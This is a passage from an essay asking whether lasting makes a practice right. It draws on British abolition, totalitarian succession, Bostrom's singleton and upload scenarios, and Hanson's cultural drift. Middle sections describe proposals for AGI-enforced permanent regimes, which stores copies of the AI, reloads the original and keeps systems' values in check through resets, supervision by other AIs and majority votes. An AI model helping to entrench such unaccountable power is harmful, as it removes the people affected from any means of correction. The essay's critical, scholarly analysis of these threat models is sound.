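Britain's campaign against the slave trade is a candidate for a moral improvement that weakened the country that made it. In the early 1800s British ships carried about half of the captives who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to make other countries stop.

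Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. The items in their table add up to 1.95 per cent, so the estimate is no more precise than "nearly 2 per cent". For comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of development aid in the late twentieth century, gave 1 per cent.

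The navy, courts and diplomats account for only 0.05 points of this total, and compensation to slave owners for 0.09. The two largest items are the lost slave trade, at 0.55, and reduced exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54. The true loss was smaller than these figures if British merchants moved their ships and money into other trades that paid nearly as well.

British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after the ban, while rivals that still used slaves more than tripled theirs. The campaign also caused a quarrel with France, a war scare with the United States and a short war with Brazil. Kaufmann and Pape found no noticeable gain in wealth or power to offset this damage.

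Britain used naval patrols to try to stop the slave trade. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes research on the patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their height and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell more when Brazil passed a law against it in 1850, partly under British pressure. Gwee and Tan examined the votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology best explained support for keeping them.

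Abolitionists won partly on principle and partly because of domestic politics. Kaufmann and Pape argue that politics was decisive at several points, because a mainstream faction needed the support of the Protestant Dissenters at the heart of the movement. They also think the Dissenters cared less about foreigners than about ridding their own society of sin and corruption. The enslaved had no votes to offer, so their own bargaining power in Parliament does not explain the reform.

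As a defender can point out, Britain was still the leading naval power in 1867, so the reform can't have been self-defeating. But this suggests that selection is too weak to remove every costly policy. If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year, a steady loss of 2 per cent of income delays each level of prosperity by about a year. A rich country can bear that cost for a long time, and could presumably bear the cost of a mildly inefficient injustice for just as long.

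### Was slavery unprofitable?

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that slave labour is the most expensive kind, because a person who can't own anything has no reason to work harder than he must. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the British sugar colonies were in decline before abolition, and that abolition suited British capitalism. If either argument explains why slavery ended, abolition would support the view that exploitation defeats itself.

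Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's claim of decline discredited, citing historians such as Seymour Drescher, who showed in 1977 that the colonies' trade was growing when Parliament acted. "Discredited" may be a little strong, since David Ryden argued in 2009 that a sugar glut and low prices helped the ban pass in 1807. But a bad sugar market doesn't show that slavery generally tends to fail.

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slavery in the United States was profitable and that slave plantations were more efficient than free farms. Other economic historians attacked their measure of efficiency and their account of how owners treated enslaved people. Few now doubt that owners made money. The price of enslaved people rose steeply in the 1850s, which is hard to explain if buyers expected the system to fail.

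Slavery may still have made the South poorer than it would otherwise have been. The economic historian Gavin Wright has argued that planters had little reason to invest in local towns and schools because their wealth was in people they could move. But a country can lose from an institution while the people who control it gain. Suppose an estate produces 100 a year with enslaved workers, of which the owner spends 20 on feeding them and keeps 80. With free workers it would produce 130, but he would have to pay 80 in wages and would keep only 50. The higher output gives the country a reason to abolish slavery, but the owner will oppose abolition because he would lose 30 a year, and he may have a seat in the legislature.

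### Was abolition inevitable?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and abolitionism grew from the efforts of a fairly small group, in which Quakers were prominent. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, MacAskill argues that slavery could plausibly have lasted much longer if the abolitionist campaign had not arisen or had failed.

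Industry alone would probably not have ended slavery. The Netherlands had one of the most commercial economies in Europe but only a weak abolitionist movement. It kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Factories can also use forced labour. Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers in 1944, most of whom had not come freely.

One reply is that this account gives too much credit to campaigners and too little to the enslaved. C. L. R. James argued for the role of the enslaved in *The Black Jacobins* (1938), his history of the revolution that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 and created Haiti. A large uprising in Jamaica in 1831 also helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not safely continue. These revolts show that the victims were not always powerless. But enslaved people had revolted since antiquity, and their revolts had usually ended in massacre, so resistance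 alone can't explain why slavery ended when it did.

Another reply is based on timing. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and France abolished slavery in 1794. If several countries moved at about the same time, they may have had a common cause, and another movement might have succeeded if the British one had failed. However, these cases were not independent. Quakers in Pennsylvania and England were in close contact, and Danish officials acted partly because they expected Britain and France to do the same. France also restored slavery in 1802 and did not abolish it again until 1848.

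MacAskill's claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun history without the Quakers. There is strong evidence that abolition could have come decades later, but it is much less certain that legal slavery could have survived to the present. Slavery generally ended when somebody with enough power outlawed it, as the magistrate did for the Moriori, or when the enslaved won a war. The historical record contains no mechanism that reliably ends it by itself. The International Labour Organization estimates that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021.

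### Evidence and ground

Even if every decent practice lasted and every exploitative one died out, so that we could tell whether a practice was right by finding out whether it lasted, lasting would not make it right. Similarly, the number of rings in a tree's trunk is excellent evidence of its age, but the rings don't make the tree old.

The defender's explanation of why exploitation fails counts against grounding moral obligations in stability. If exploitation fails because it injures people, the injury is already a reason not to exploit anyone.

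We could also discover a match between decent practices and lasting ones only if we had a way to tell which practices are decent that didn't depend on whether they last. Someone who used "decent" to mean "lasting" would find a perfect match without looking at any history, and would learn nothing about slavery from it.

Persistence can still count as some evidence in a custom's favour. People who inherit an old custom may not know its purpose, but its age is some reason to think it has one. Suppose that 80 per cent of decent customs last a century, compared with 40 per cent of exploitative ones. If we first think a custom is equally likely to be either, learning that it has lasted a century raises the chance that it is decent from one half to two-thirds.

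That changes if we also learn that the people who lose by the custom have never been able to resist it. Exploitative customs of that kind might last as often as decent ones, say 80 per cent of the time. The custom's age would then not be evidence either way, and the chance that it is decent would go back to one half. Persistence is therefore weakest as evidence where the victims are most helpless, and those victims most need a moral standard that doesn't depend on their strength.

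If a custom were right because it persisted, its victims' helplessness would count in its favour. In Jamaica, people who escaped from slavery could hide in the mountains, and communities of them fought the British and won a treaty in 1739. Barbados is small and fairly flat, and planters had cleared most of its forest by the late seventeenth century, so runaways had few places to go. Slavery was easier to maintain there and might have lasted longer than in Jamaica if Parliament had not abolished it on both islands, but the people enslaved in Barbados had the same claim to be free as those in Jamaica.

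## How a regime or a set of values could be made permanent

Slavery in Barbados ended because the British Parliament outlawed it. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no outside legislature to overrule it, and some philosophers and economists think its rulers could also remove the other causes that have ended past regimes. This would produce lock-in, in which institutions or values stay fixed for a very long time, with little chance of reversal. Whether lock-in is possible is a separate question from whether it would be bad.

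### Why regimes and values have always changed

Rulers die, and their successors often want something else. Ideas change as people pass them on. A child learns her parents' religion imperfectly and picks up other beliefs from her friends. Foreign armies remove governments that nobody at home could, as in Germany in 1945. Droughts, epidemics and inventions upset arrangements that suited older conditions. Rulers also ruin themselves. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Sonin observes that many dictatorships end up making a series of disastrous decisions, such as Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait. He traces them both to leaders who miscalculate and to the institutions around those leaders.

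Some values change very slowly. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should reflect, points out that values and institutions reinforce each other, and that some values have outlived the institutions that produced them. For example, the economist Luigi Guiso and his colleagues found that Italian towns that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more voluntary associations than similar towns that did not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse attribute the long lives of some religions and political institutions partly to scriptures and constitutions, which people can copy unchanged. But even the oldest of these have lasted only a few thousand years.

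### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something still in existence comes to an end. If the hazard is h per century and never changes, the chance of lasting n centuries is (1 − h)ⁿ. Small differences in h matter enormously over long periods:

| Hazard per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
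| 0.1% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.007% | 99% | 50% |

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each century would be remarkably secure by historical standards, but that risk would have to be about 140 times lower for the regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

When separate causes each have a small chance of ending a regime, the chances roughly add up. Suppose death, drifting ideas, rivals, changing conditions and rulers' mistakes each have a 0.2 per cent chance of ending a regime in a given century, for a total of about 1 per cent. A regime that eliminated four of the five would still have only about 2 chances in a billion of lasting a million years. Rulers who want permanence have to deal with nearly every cause of change, so a proposal that addresses only one or two achieves little by itself.

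These tiny chances assume that we know the hazard. If we think there is a 1-in-20 chance that a regime could get its hazard close to zero, we should give it about a 1-in-20 chance of lasting a million years. The dispute over lock-in is mostly about whether any regime could get its hazard that low.

### Succession and the outside world

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines how rulers might prolong totalitarian regimes. Such regimes try to remake human beings through an official ideology, a single party and police terror. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent to totalitarianism or accidental.

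Caplan argues that changes in leadership, not bad government, ended totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform began later, when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for the post.

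Officials lost faith in the system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shield its future leaders from such comparisons by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But an isolated country can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind, and eventually its rivals may be able to overthrow the regime at little risk.

A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as safe for its rulers, although any province that broke away might become freer and set an example.

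Caplan expects better surveillance to matter less, because the main danger to these regimes is hidden sceptics at the top of the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify them, and drugs that greatly extended a leader's life would make successions rare. Caplan was speculating in 2008, and no regime is known to select its leaders by such tests.

The historical evidence is also limited, as Caplan acknowledges. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and those of the Soviet bloc fell together, so their collapse counts as roughly one observation. North Korea, an isolated regime, has survived two successions, both from father to son, in 1994 and 2011. But a regime with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each succession, and a succession every 25 years, has only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

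Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a one-in-five chance. He admits that his figures are guesses. They also concern something much easier than permanence, since a regime with about a 6.7 per cent chance of ending each century would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

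### Institutions run by machines

Caplan's rulers still depend on human officials, whose loyalty may waver. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all the mental work people do, would make it possible to replace those officials. MacAskill summarises how this would work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve its constitution for ever. It would

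1. build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution
2. give it control of the police and the army, or make their robots obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear
3. store copies of the numbers that determine the AGI's behaviour in many places
4. reload the original from time to time, to check whether the systems now in use have kept its goals.

The plan preserves the original AGI, which, unlike a written text, can make judgments. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, allowed racial segregation on trains. In 1954 different justices held that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the Constitution.

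Digital copying also works differently from teaching a child. Suppose each stored digit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming corrupted before the next inspection. If inspectors compare three copies and restore the majority value, they get a digit wrong only when at least two copies are corrupted, which happens about 3 times in a million. With five copies, the figure is about 1 in 100 million. More copies and more frequent inspections can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, provided the copies fail independently.

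If the plan worked, the deaths of officials, copying errors, disloyalty in the army and many natural disasters would no longer cause change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a well-prepared institution could survive even an eruption or impact that darkened the sky for years, by using energy sources that do not depend on sunlight.

But the plan assumes that engineers could give an AGI exactly the goals they intended, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also assumes that the institution has enough power to defeat any opponent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's longest forecast is that the institution would last at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and enabled it to defend itself. They claim this would be feasible, but largely leave open how likely anyone is to do it.

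### Long lives, designed successors and claims on space

MacAskill adds several ways of keeping values in place that do not require a written constitution. If Stalin had been able to make digital copies of his mind in the 1950s, he could have gone on ruling and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would not have needed to choose a loyal successor. This assumes that the copies would stay loyal to one another, but they might not have trusted each other.

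Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems and that their makers will choose their preferences. He thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all wanted to obey would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, each generation might give the next its own moral views, removing the fresh start that has allowed moral change in the past.

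People might also make their own values permanent. A zealot who could edit his own mind might make himself unable to doubt his religion and add a wish never to undo the change. This assumes he could alter one conviction without disturbing others he relied on. The change would have little effect on society unless people like him held power.

Other proposals concern disruption from outside. If a civilisation eventually discovered every important technology, new inventions would no longer destabilise it. Superintelligent advisers might help rulers foresee disasters and avoid blunders like Saddam's, but rulers might not follow their advice. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, and a ruler might design advisers who flattered him.

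Space could protect a regime from conquest. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. If a star system were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed it first could keep it indefinitely. Many powers could then each become permanent without any of them ruling the others. But we can only guess whether defence would be easier, because the weapons do not exist. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

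Writers also disagree about whether one power could come to dominate the world. Caplan doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the others. MacAskill thinks AI may speed up its own development so sharply that a small lead becomes a decisive one. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that such an "intelligence explosion" begins within ten years at more than one in three. Much of the case for a single permanent power depends on that forecast and on how quickly rivals could copy the leader's advances.

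MacAskill argues that powerful people would probably use these methods if they had them, because they have so often tried to entrench their views. Between 1209 and 1229, for example, Pope Innocent III and his successors waged a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The crusade is good evidence that powerful people want to entrench their views, but wiping out Catharism did not prevent another heresy from spreading in the same region, where many towns had turned Protestant by the 1560s.

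### From ten years to a million

None of these technologies has to exist when a regime takes power. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably keep power for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40. He calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. It reaches a million years during the seventeenth period, and its chance of getting through all seventeen is

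0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17.

If it had instead kept facing a 10 per cent risk every 10 years, it would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting its first century. If its risk of falling also halves from one period to the next, its chance of lasting for ever is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

The calculation shows that a regime could last forever without ever being perfectly secure, but only if the hazard can keep falling. If some danger that nobody can remove adds even 0.1 per cent per century to the hazard, the chance of lasting a million years is at most 1 in 22,000. Nobody knows whether such a danger exists.

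MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have started a process of this kind. Liberal values have survived in recognisable form in the United States for about 250 years, and they might last far longer if the country were the first to develop superintelligence and wrote them into institutions that AGI enforced. However, 250 years of survival is weak evidence about how likely these values are to be lost over a million years.

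### Would the goals stay the same?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson objects that an immortal being may still change its values. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age biologically, but people keep altering it, and it tends to stop working well over time.

A defender of lock-in can reply that companies change partly because their staff change, whereas an institution run by copies of one mind would keep the same staff. The comparison with software is harder to answer. A program can fail even when its code is unchanged, because the machines and other programs around it have changed. Similarly, a perfectly preserved AGI might be unable to apply its constitution to a world its designers never imagined.

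To judge a case in the year 12,000, the original AGI would have to learn what had happened since it was stored, and the way it learned this might influence its verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest loading several copies, teaching them in different ways and having them discuss the answer. A majority vote would settle any remaining disagreement, but it would not show what the founders would have wanted.

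Perfect storage is therefore not enough to prevent drift. A contributor to *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an online discussion, complains that enthusiasts treat error correction as if it worked at every level of a system. It can restore a digit because there is a record of its earlier value, but when an AGI forms a new habit or concept, there may be no earlier record to compare it with. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise a version of this problem. If an AGI's values were spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning new facts might change them.

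Proposed ways to keep AI systems' values from changing include frequent resets, supervision by other AI systems and votes among systems with different experiences. Votes can cancel out random changes, but not an error that every system makes because they share a design. As a last resort, an institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its mind, or could even halt technological progress. That would leave it less able to deal with surprises, and if it halted progress too early, it might still be confined to Earth when the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

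They also concede that institutions that keep thinking about ethics might all end up with similar values, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could lock in whatever values they liked.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the persistence of biological values to the fact that living things must constantly regulate their own bodies to survive. Current AI systems have only the preferences they acquired in training, which is a reason not to expect them to guard a constitution by themselves. But the plan relies on storage and inspection to keep values in place, so it does not obviously need machines with a drive to survive.

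### Would a rigid regime lose to a flexible one?

A reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one destroyed another, and natural selection would begin again among them. Rulers who refused to change would then risk losing to rivals who adapted.

But a regime can keep its goals fixed while changing its methods. A monastery can keep the same rule for centuries while replacing its candles with electric light. In a contest between AGI-run institutions, each might use the best available weapons, whatever its goals. Some goals, however, would put an institution at a disadvantage. One committed to leaving half its planets as wilderness would have fewer factories than a rival with no such commitment. Fixed goals are therefore safest where there are no rivals, or where defence is so easy that a poorer power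 can protect itself.

Hanson doubts that any power could take over the world as suddenly as he thinks MacAskill's argument requires. Even if one did, he expects it to face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is a reason to doubt that a regime could last for ever, but it hardly affects whether one could last a million years.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, criticizes the condition that most of the great powers agree to set up the institution. He calls it utopian to expect them to choose world peace while climate change increasingly strains them. This is a strong objection to lock-in by agreement, but not to lock-in by a single power that gains a decisive lead or by many powers that cannot conquer one another.

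Schliesser also complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects institutions. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. MacAskill's example of a time when values were still open to change is China's Hundred Schools of Thought. Schliesser notes that this was also the Warring States period, when no empire could impose a single doctrine. If Schliesser is right, AGI might preserve many competing sets of values unless one institution controlled it.

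### A model of values that lag behind

Researchers have begun to model how AI might slow changes in values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant that gradually learns their values. Because the assistant's picture of its user's values is based on the past, it pulls her back towards values she used to hold. Her experience pulls her towards the values that would serve her best in current conditions, which keep changing.

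A simplified version with one user and one value shows the effect. Let conditions move by v per step, let w be the strength of the pull from experience, α the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ the speed at which it updates its picture. Once everything is moving at the same pace, the assistant's picture trails the user's values by v/λ, and her values trail conditions by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

If α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, a user's values lag four times as far behind as they would without an assistant. The user may not notice the lag, because people in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both they and the assistant are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that adapt as conditions change.

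The model shows what follows from its assumptions, not how real people respond to AI. Tomašev and colleagues cite some experimental evidence that AI can influence beliefs. In a 2024 study, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. That is a long time for one conversation to have an effect, but it is far from permanent.

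Even in the model, an assistant cannot make values permanent while experience still has some influence. If the assistant never updates its picture (λ = 0) and w = 0.1, the user's values still move a quarter as fast as conditions do. They stop moving only if conditions stop changing or experience no longer affects her. A regime that wanted permanence would have to bring about one or the other for everyone who held power.

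## What permanent regimes show about persistence as a moral standard

Nobody knows whether a regime could make itself permanent, but imagining one is a good way to test views that favour persistence. In one possible history, a tyranny lasts a million years, and its rulers work most people to exhaustion and kill anyone who complains. In another, a republic governs the same number of people decently for a thousand years, then breaks up, and its citizens join neighbouring countries. If lasting makes an arrangement right, the tyranny is better than the republic because it lasts a thousand times as long.

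A natural revision is to say that the longest-lasting arrangement is best unless it oppresses people. The tendency of oppressive regimes to fall can't justify this exception, because this regime lasts a million years. If oppression matters because of what it does to the people living under the regime, the revised standard includes a value that has nothing to do with lasting, and that value is strong enough to outweigh an extra 999,000 years.

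### What the comparison assumes

The comparison makes sense only if lasting is a matter of degree. But persistence ethics in its bluntest form is only a pass-or-fail test, and the tyranny passes it. Whether the republic passes depends on why it broke up. Even if it passes, the test gives us no reason to prefer it to the tyranny.

The comparison also works with much shorter periods, which matters because a tyranny may not be able to last a million years. Germany's Weimar Republic lasted about 14 years, while the North Korean regime has lasted since 1948. The example uses a million years only to rule out the hope that better regimes will eventually outlast worse ones.

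It also matters what is supposed to last. A defender who cares only about the persistence of humanity doesn't have to prefer the tyranny, since humanity outlives the republic too, but can't say that the tyranny is worse. The choice is harder if humanity dies out along with the republic. Even people who hate tyranny might then hesitate to choose the republic, because a million years leaves time for an escape, and some lives under the tyranny might be worth living. Both reasons concern what the lives contain. If nobody ever escapes and every life is worse than no life at all, there is little reason to want the extra years.

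If civilisation is the thing that has to last, human extinction matters less than it might seem, because another civilisation could replace ours. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. If we put both chances at one half, our part of the cosmos stays empty only one time in four. Someone who wanted there to be a civilisation, and did not mind which, would then have only about a quarter as much reason to prevent human extinction as they would if nothing could replace us. These figures are guesses. Anyone who cares which civilisation survives, however, has to compare how good the candidates would be.

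A defender of persistence as a moral standard can consistently accept that the tyranny is better. But suppose a woman in the tyranny's mines finds a way to bring it down, and knows that the free society that follows will last only a century. On this view, she ought to leave the regime alone. She has no reason to care that the regime would otherwise last much longer, so the defender needs to give her another reason to leave it in place.

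The defender also has to explain why we should distrust our judgment that the tyranny is worse but trust our judgment that survival matters. Evolution may well explain why people hate being dominated, but it explains the fear of death at least as well, so it gives us no reason to distrust only the first judgment.

### Duration as a multiplier

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests a better way to think about duration. He assesses the long-term importance of bringing about a state of affairs by three things: its significance, which is how much value it adds on average while it lasts, its persistence, which is how long it lasts, and its contingency, which is the extent to which it would not have come about anyway. Multiplying them gives its long-term value:

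significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose a century of the republic is worth 50, a century of the tyranny is worth −50, and whatever would have existed instead of either is worth zero. If neither would have arisen anyway, the totals are as follows:

| | Value per century | Centuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic | +50 | 10 | +500 |
| Tyranny | −50 | 10,000 | −500,000 |

The tyranny is a thousand times worse than it would have been if it had lasted only as long as the republic. Multiplying a regime's value per century by the number of centuries it lasts changes how good or bad it is in total, but can't make a bad regime good or a good one bad. If each century is worth zero, the total is still zero after a million years.

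Contingency matters when we judge the people involved. Suppose a general helps to found the tyranny, but there was an 80 per cent chance that somebody else would have founded much the same one without her. The contingency is 0.2, so the expected effect of her help is −100,000. That is only a fifth of the total, but it is 200 times as large as all the good the republic did.

This way of counting also explains why persistence can look valuable in itself. People usually try to preserve things they already think are good, such as forests, languages and friendships, and it is better for those things to last longer.

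Because significance is an average, it can hide a change for the better. If the tyranny reformed after 100 centuries, and each of the remaining 9,900 was worth 10, the total would be

100 × (−50) + 9,900 × 10 = +94,000.

A regime makes itself permanent by removing the ways it could change. The more fully it does this, the less reason a defender of persistence as a moral standard has to hope that the regime will improve.

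The objection to the tyranny requires only that another century of the same misery does not make things better. It doesn't depend on adding up value across lives and centuries, which some philosophers doubt we can do.

The regimes most able to last might also be worse than average. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become dictators of the world are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. He also points out that moral progress often depends on having to justify oneself to opponents, which a world dictator need never do. If he is right, we should expect a permanent dictatorship to do more harm per century than an average government, and to do it for longer.

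### Outlasting the competition

Something can last because it beats its rivals or because it has none. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) examined persistence through competition and ended up proposing persistence without rivals.

He was arguing against the optimistic view that evolution, having produced minds, language and wealth, will go on producing good things. Past success may have been luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where it survived, so we can learn little about the odds from our own history. And even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, conditions may stop favouring what we value about it.

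Bostrom imagines that people learn to copy human minds into computers. One of these copies, or uploads, finds it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialist program than to do its own. Later it hires a second program to put its thoughts into words and a third to make its decisions. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. In the end there may be no whole minds left, only components that trade with one another and feel nothing, so nobody would benefit from such a world even if it were immensely rich.

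In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but jokes, love, music and sport no longer help anyone compete. The minds that multiply are those willing to do dull work without a break.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a form of showing off, like the peacock's tail, because many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates. Uploads might also prove their abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them.

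Selection is fairly weak among people in rich countries, who have far fewer children than they could support. It would be much stronger among uploads, whose population could double within days. Unless somebody limited copying, their numbers would grow faster than the economy, and incomes would fall to subsistence.

This would be a great loss even if the minds that enjoy life survived. Suppose they and the drudges start with equal wealth, and theirs grows by 2 per cent a year while the drudges' grows by 3 per cent. After 500 years, the minds that enjoy life are about 20,000 times richer than they were, but they own less than 1 per cent of everything. The drudges have used the rest of the available energy and matter for purposes that do nobody much good.

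Bostrom sees no strong reason to think these scenarios either likely or unlikely. They depend on a technology that does not exist, and whole minds might turn out to work better than collections of parts. But if the scenarios are even possible, they are a problem for persistence as a moral standard, because that standard implies that the components would deserve to win. Bostrom compares this to a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

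### Having no competitors

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent such an outcome. One is to stop the ruthless competitors from arising. This might require banning new forms of social organisation and experiments with minds, and he calls the resulting "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. This approach would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves.

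The other is to change the incentives, for example by taxing minds that outsource their thinking and subsidising those that don't. Voluntary gifts would probably not be enough. A million people might all want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one gift makes almost no difference, so nobody gives. A single country could not solve the problem either, because it would fall behind countries without the tax.

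Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers or even a shared moral code that included its own enforcement. It would have no outside rivals, and it would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution.

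That description also fits a regime that could lock itself in. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global, oppressive regime. He adds that a singleton could interfere very little in people's lives and leave room for new ways of living. But a singleton with the power to stop the drudges from taking over could also stop a democratic opposition.

Anyone who favours whatever persists has to approve of whichever outcome occurs, because the winner is what lasted, whether that is the drudges or a world dictator who stops them. Someone who is alarmed by both prospects is judging them by some other standard.

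### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson doubts that a world power could lock in its values. He thinks we should worry more about how freely modern culture is changing, which he believes is making it maladaptive, meaning that it is losing the habits that would keep it going. *My Culture Posts*, an index on his blog, lists more than 50 posts on the subject, nearly all from late 2023 to early 2025.

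In the podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson argues that natural selection can keep cultures adapted only if there are many of them, bad ones fail quickly, circumstances change slowly, and cultures do not change much at random. In 1700 there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people. They lived close to starvation, so if a village had a harmful custom, its neighbours soon absorbed it. The world economy took about a thousand years to double, and people tried to live as their parents had.

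All of this has since changed. Governments turned the villages into one or two hundred nations, whose elites now closely resemble one another. Wealth and peace keep nearly every culture alive, whatever its customs. The economy doubles in less than 20 years, so cultures have more to adapt to. Activists, often young, change customs on purpose, usually for reasons that have little to do with whether the new ones will last.

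Hanson accepts that businesses and inventors still improve quickly. He worries about rules that whole societies enforce, because those can improve only if different societies try different rules. For example, almost every country bans kidney sales. Only Iran has a legal market, so the rest of the world learns little about whether the ban is wise.

He points to falling birth rates as the clearest sign of trouble. He expects population, then the economy, then innovation to decline, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), become dominant, much as Christians did in the Roman Empire. He says these are good people but do not share his commitment to open inquiry. Democracy and equality between men and women might be lost too.

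Hanson's forecast is less convincing than his diagnosis. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if they keep doubling every 20 years, as he says they have for over a century, there will be about 410 million in 200 years. Reaching eight billion would take nearly 290 years, and most of their children would have to stay in the community throughout. Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, judges the claim about innovation to be the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people have fewer new ideas, but the economist Charles Jones said that his own results of this kind were "not a forecast". Universities and better machines might make up for a smaller population.

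The essay also suggests that Hanson's reasoning may be circular. He wants to save parts of modern culture from natural selection, but that culture is supposedly dying because it resists natural selection. The circularity disappears if we distinguish "adaptive" from "good". Someone who values open inquiry has reason to adopt habits that will keep a community of inquirers going, perhaps including having larger families, but no reason to adopt habits that would preserve the community by ending the inquiry.

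Hanson seems to think the same way. He expects that we can save only a few of the things we value and will have to combine them with something adaptive. This is prudent advice for people who already value those things, and it doesn't require the claim that persistence grounds obligation. In 2026 he wrote in *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless we find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". Famine kept the villages of 1700 adapted, but that isn't a good reason to want it back.

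### One culture or many

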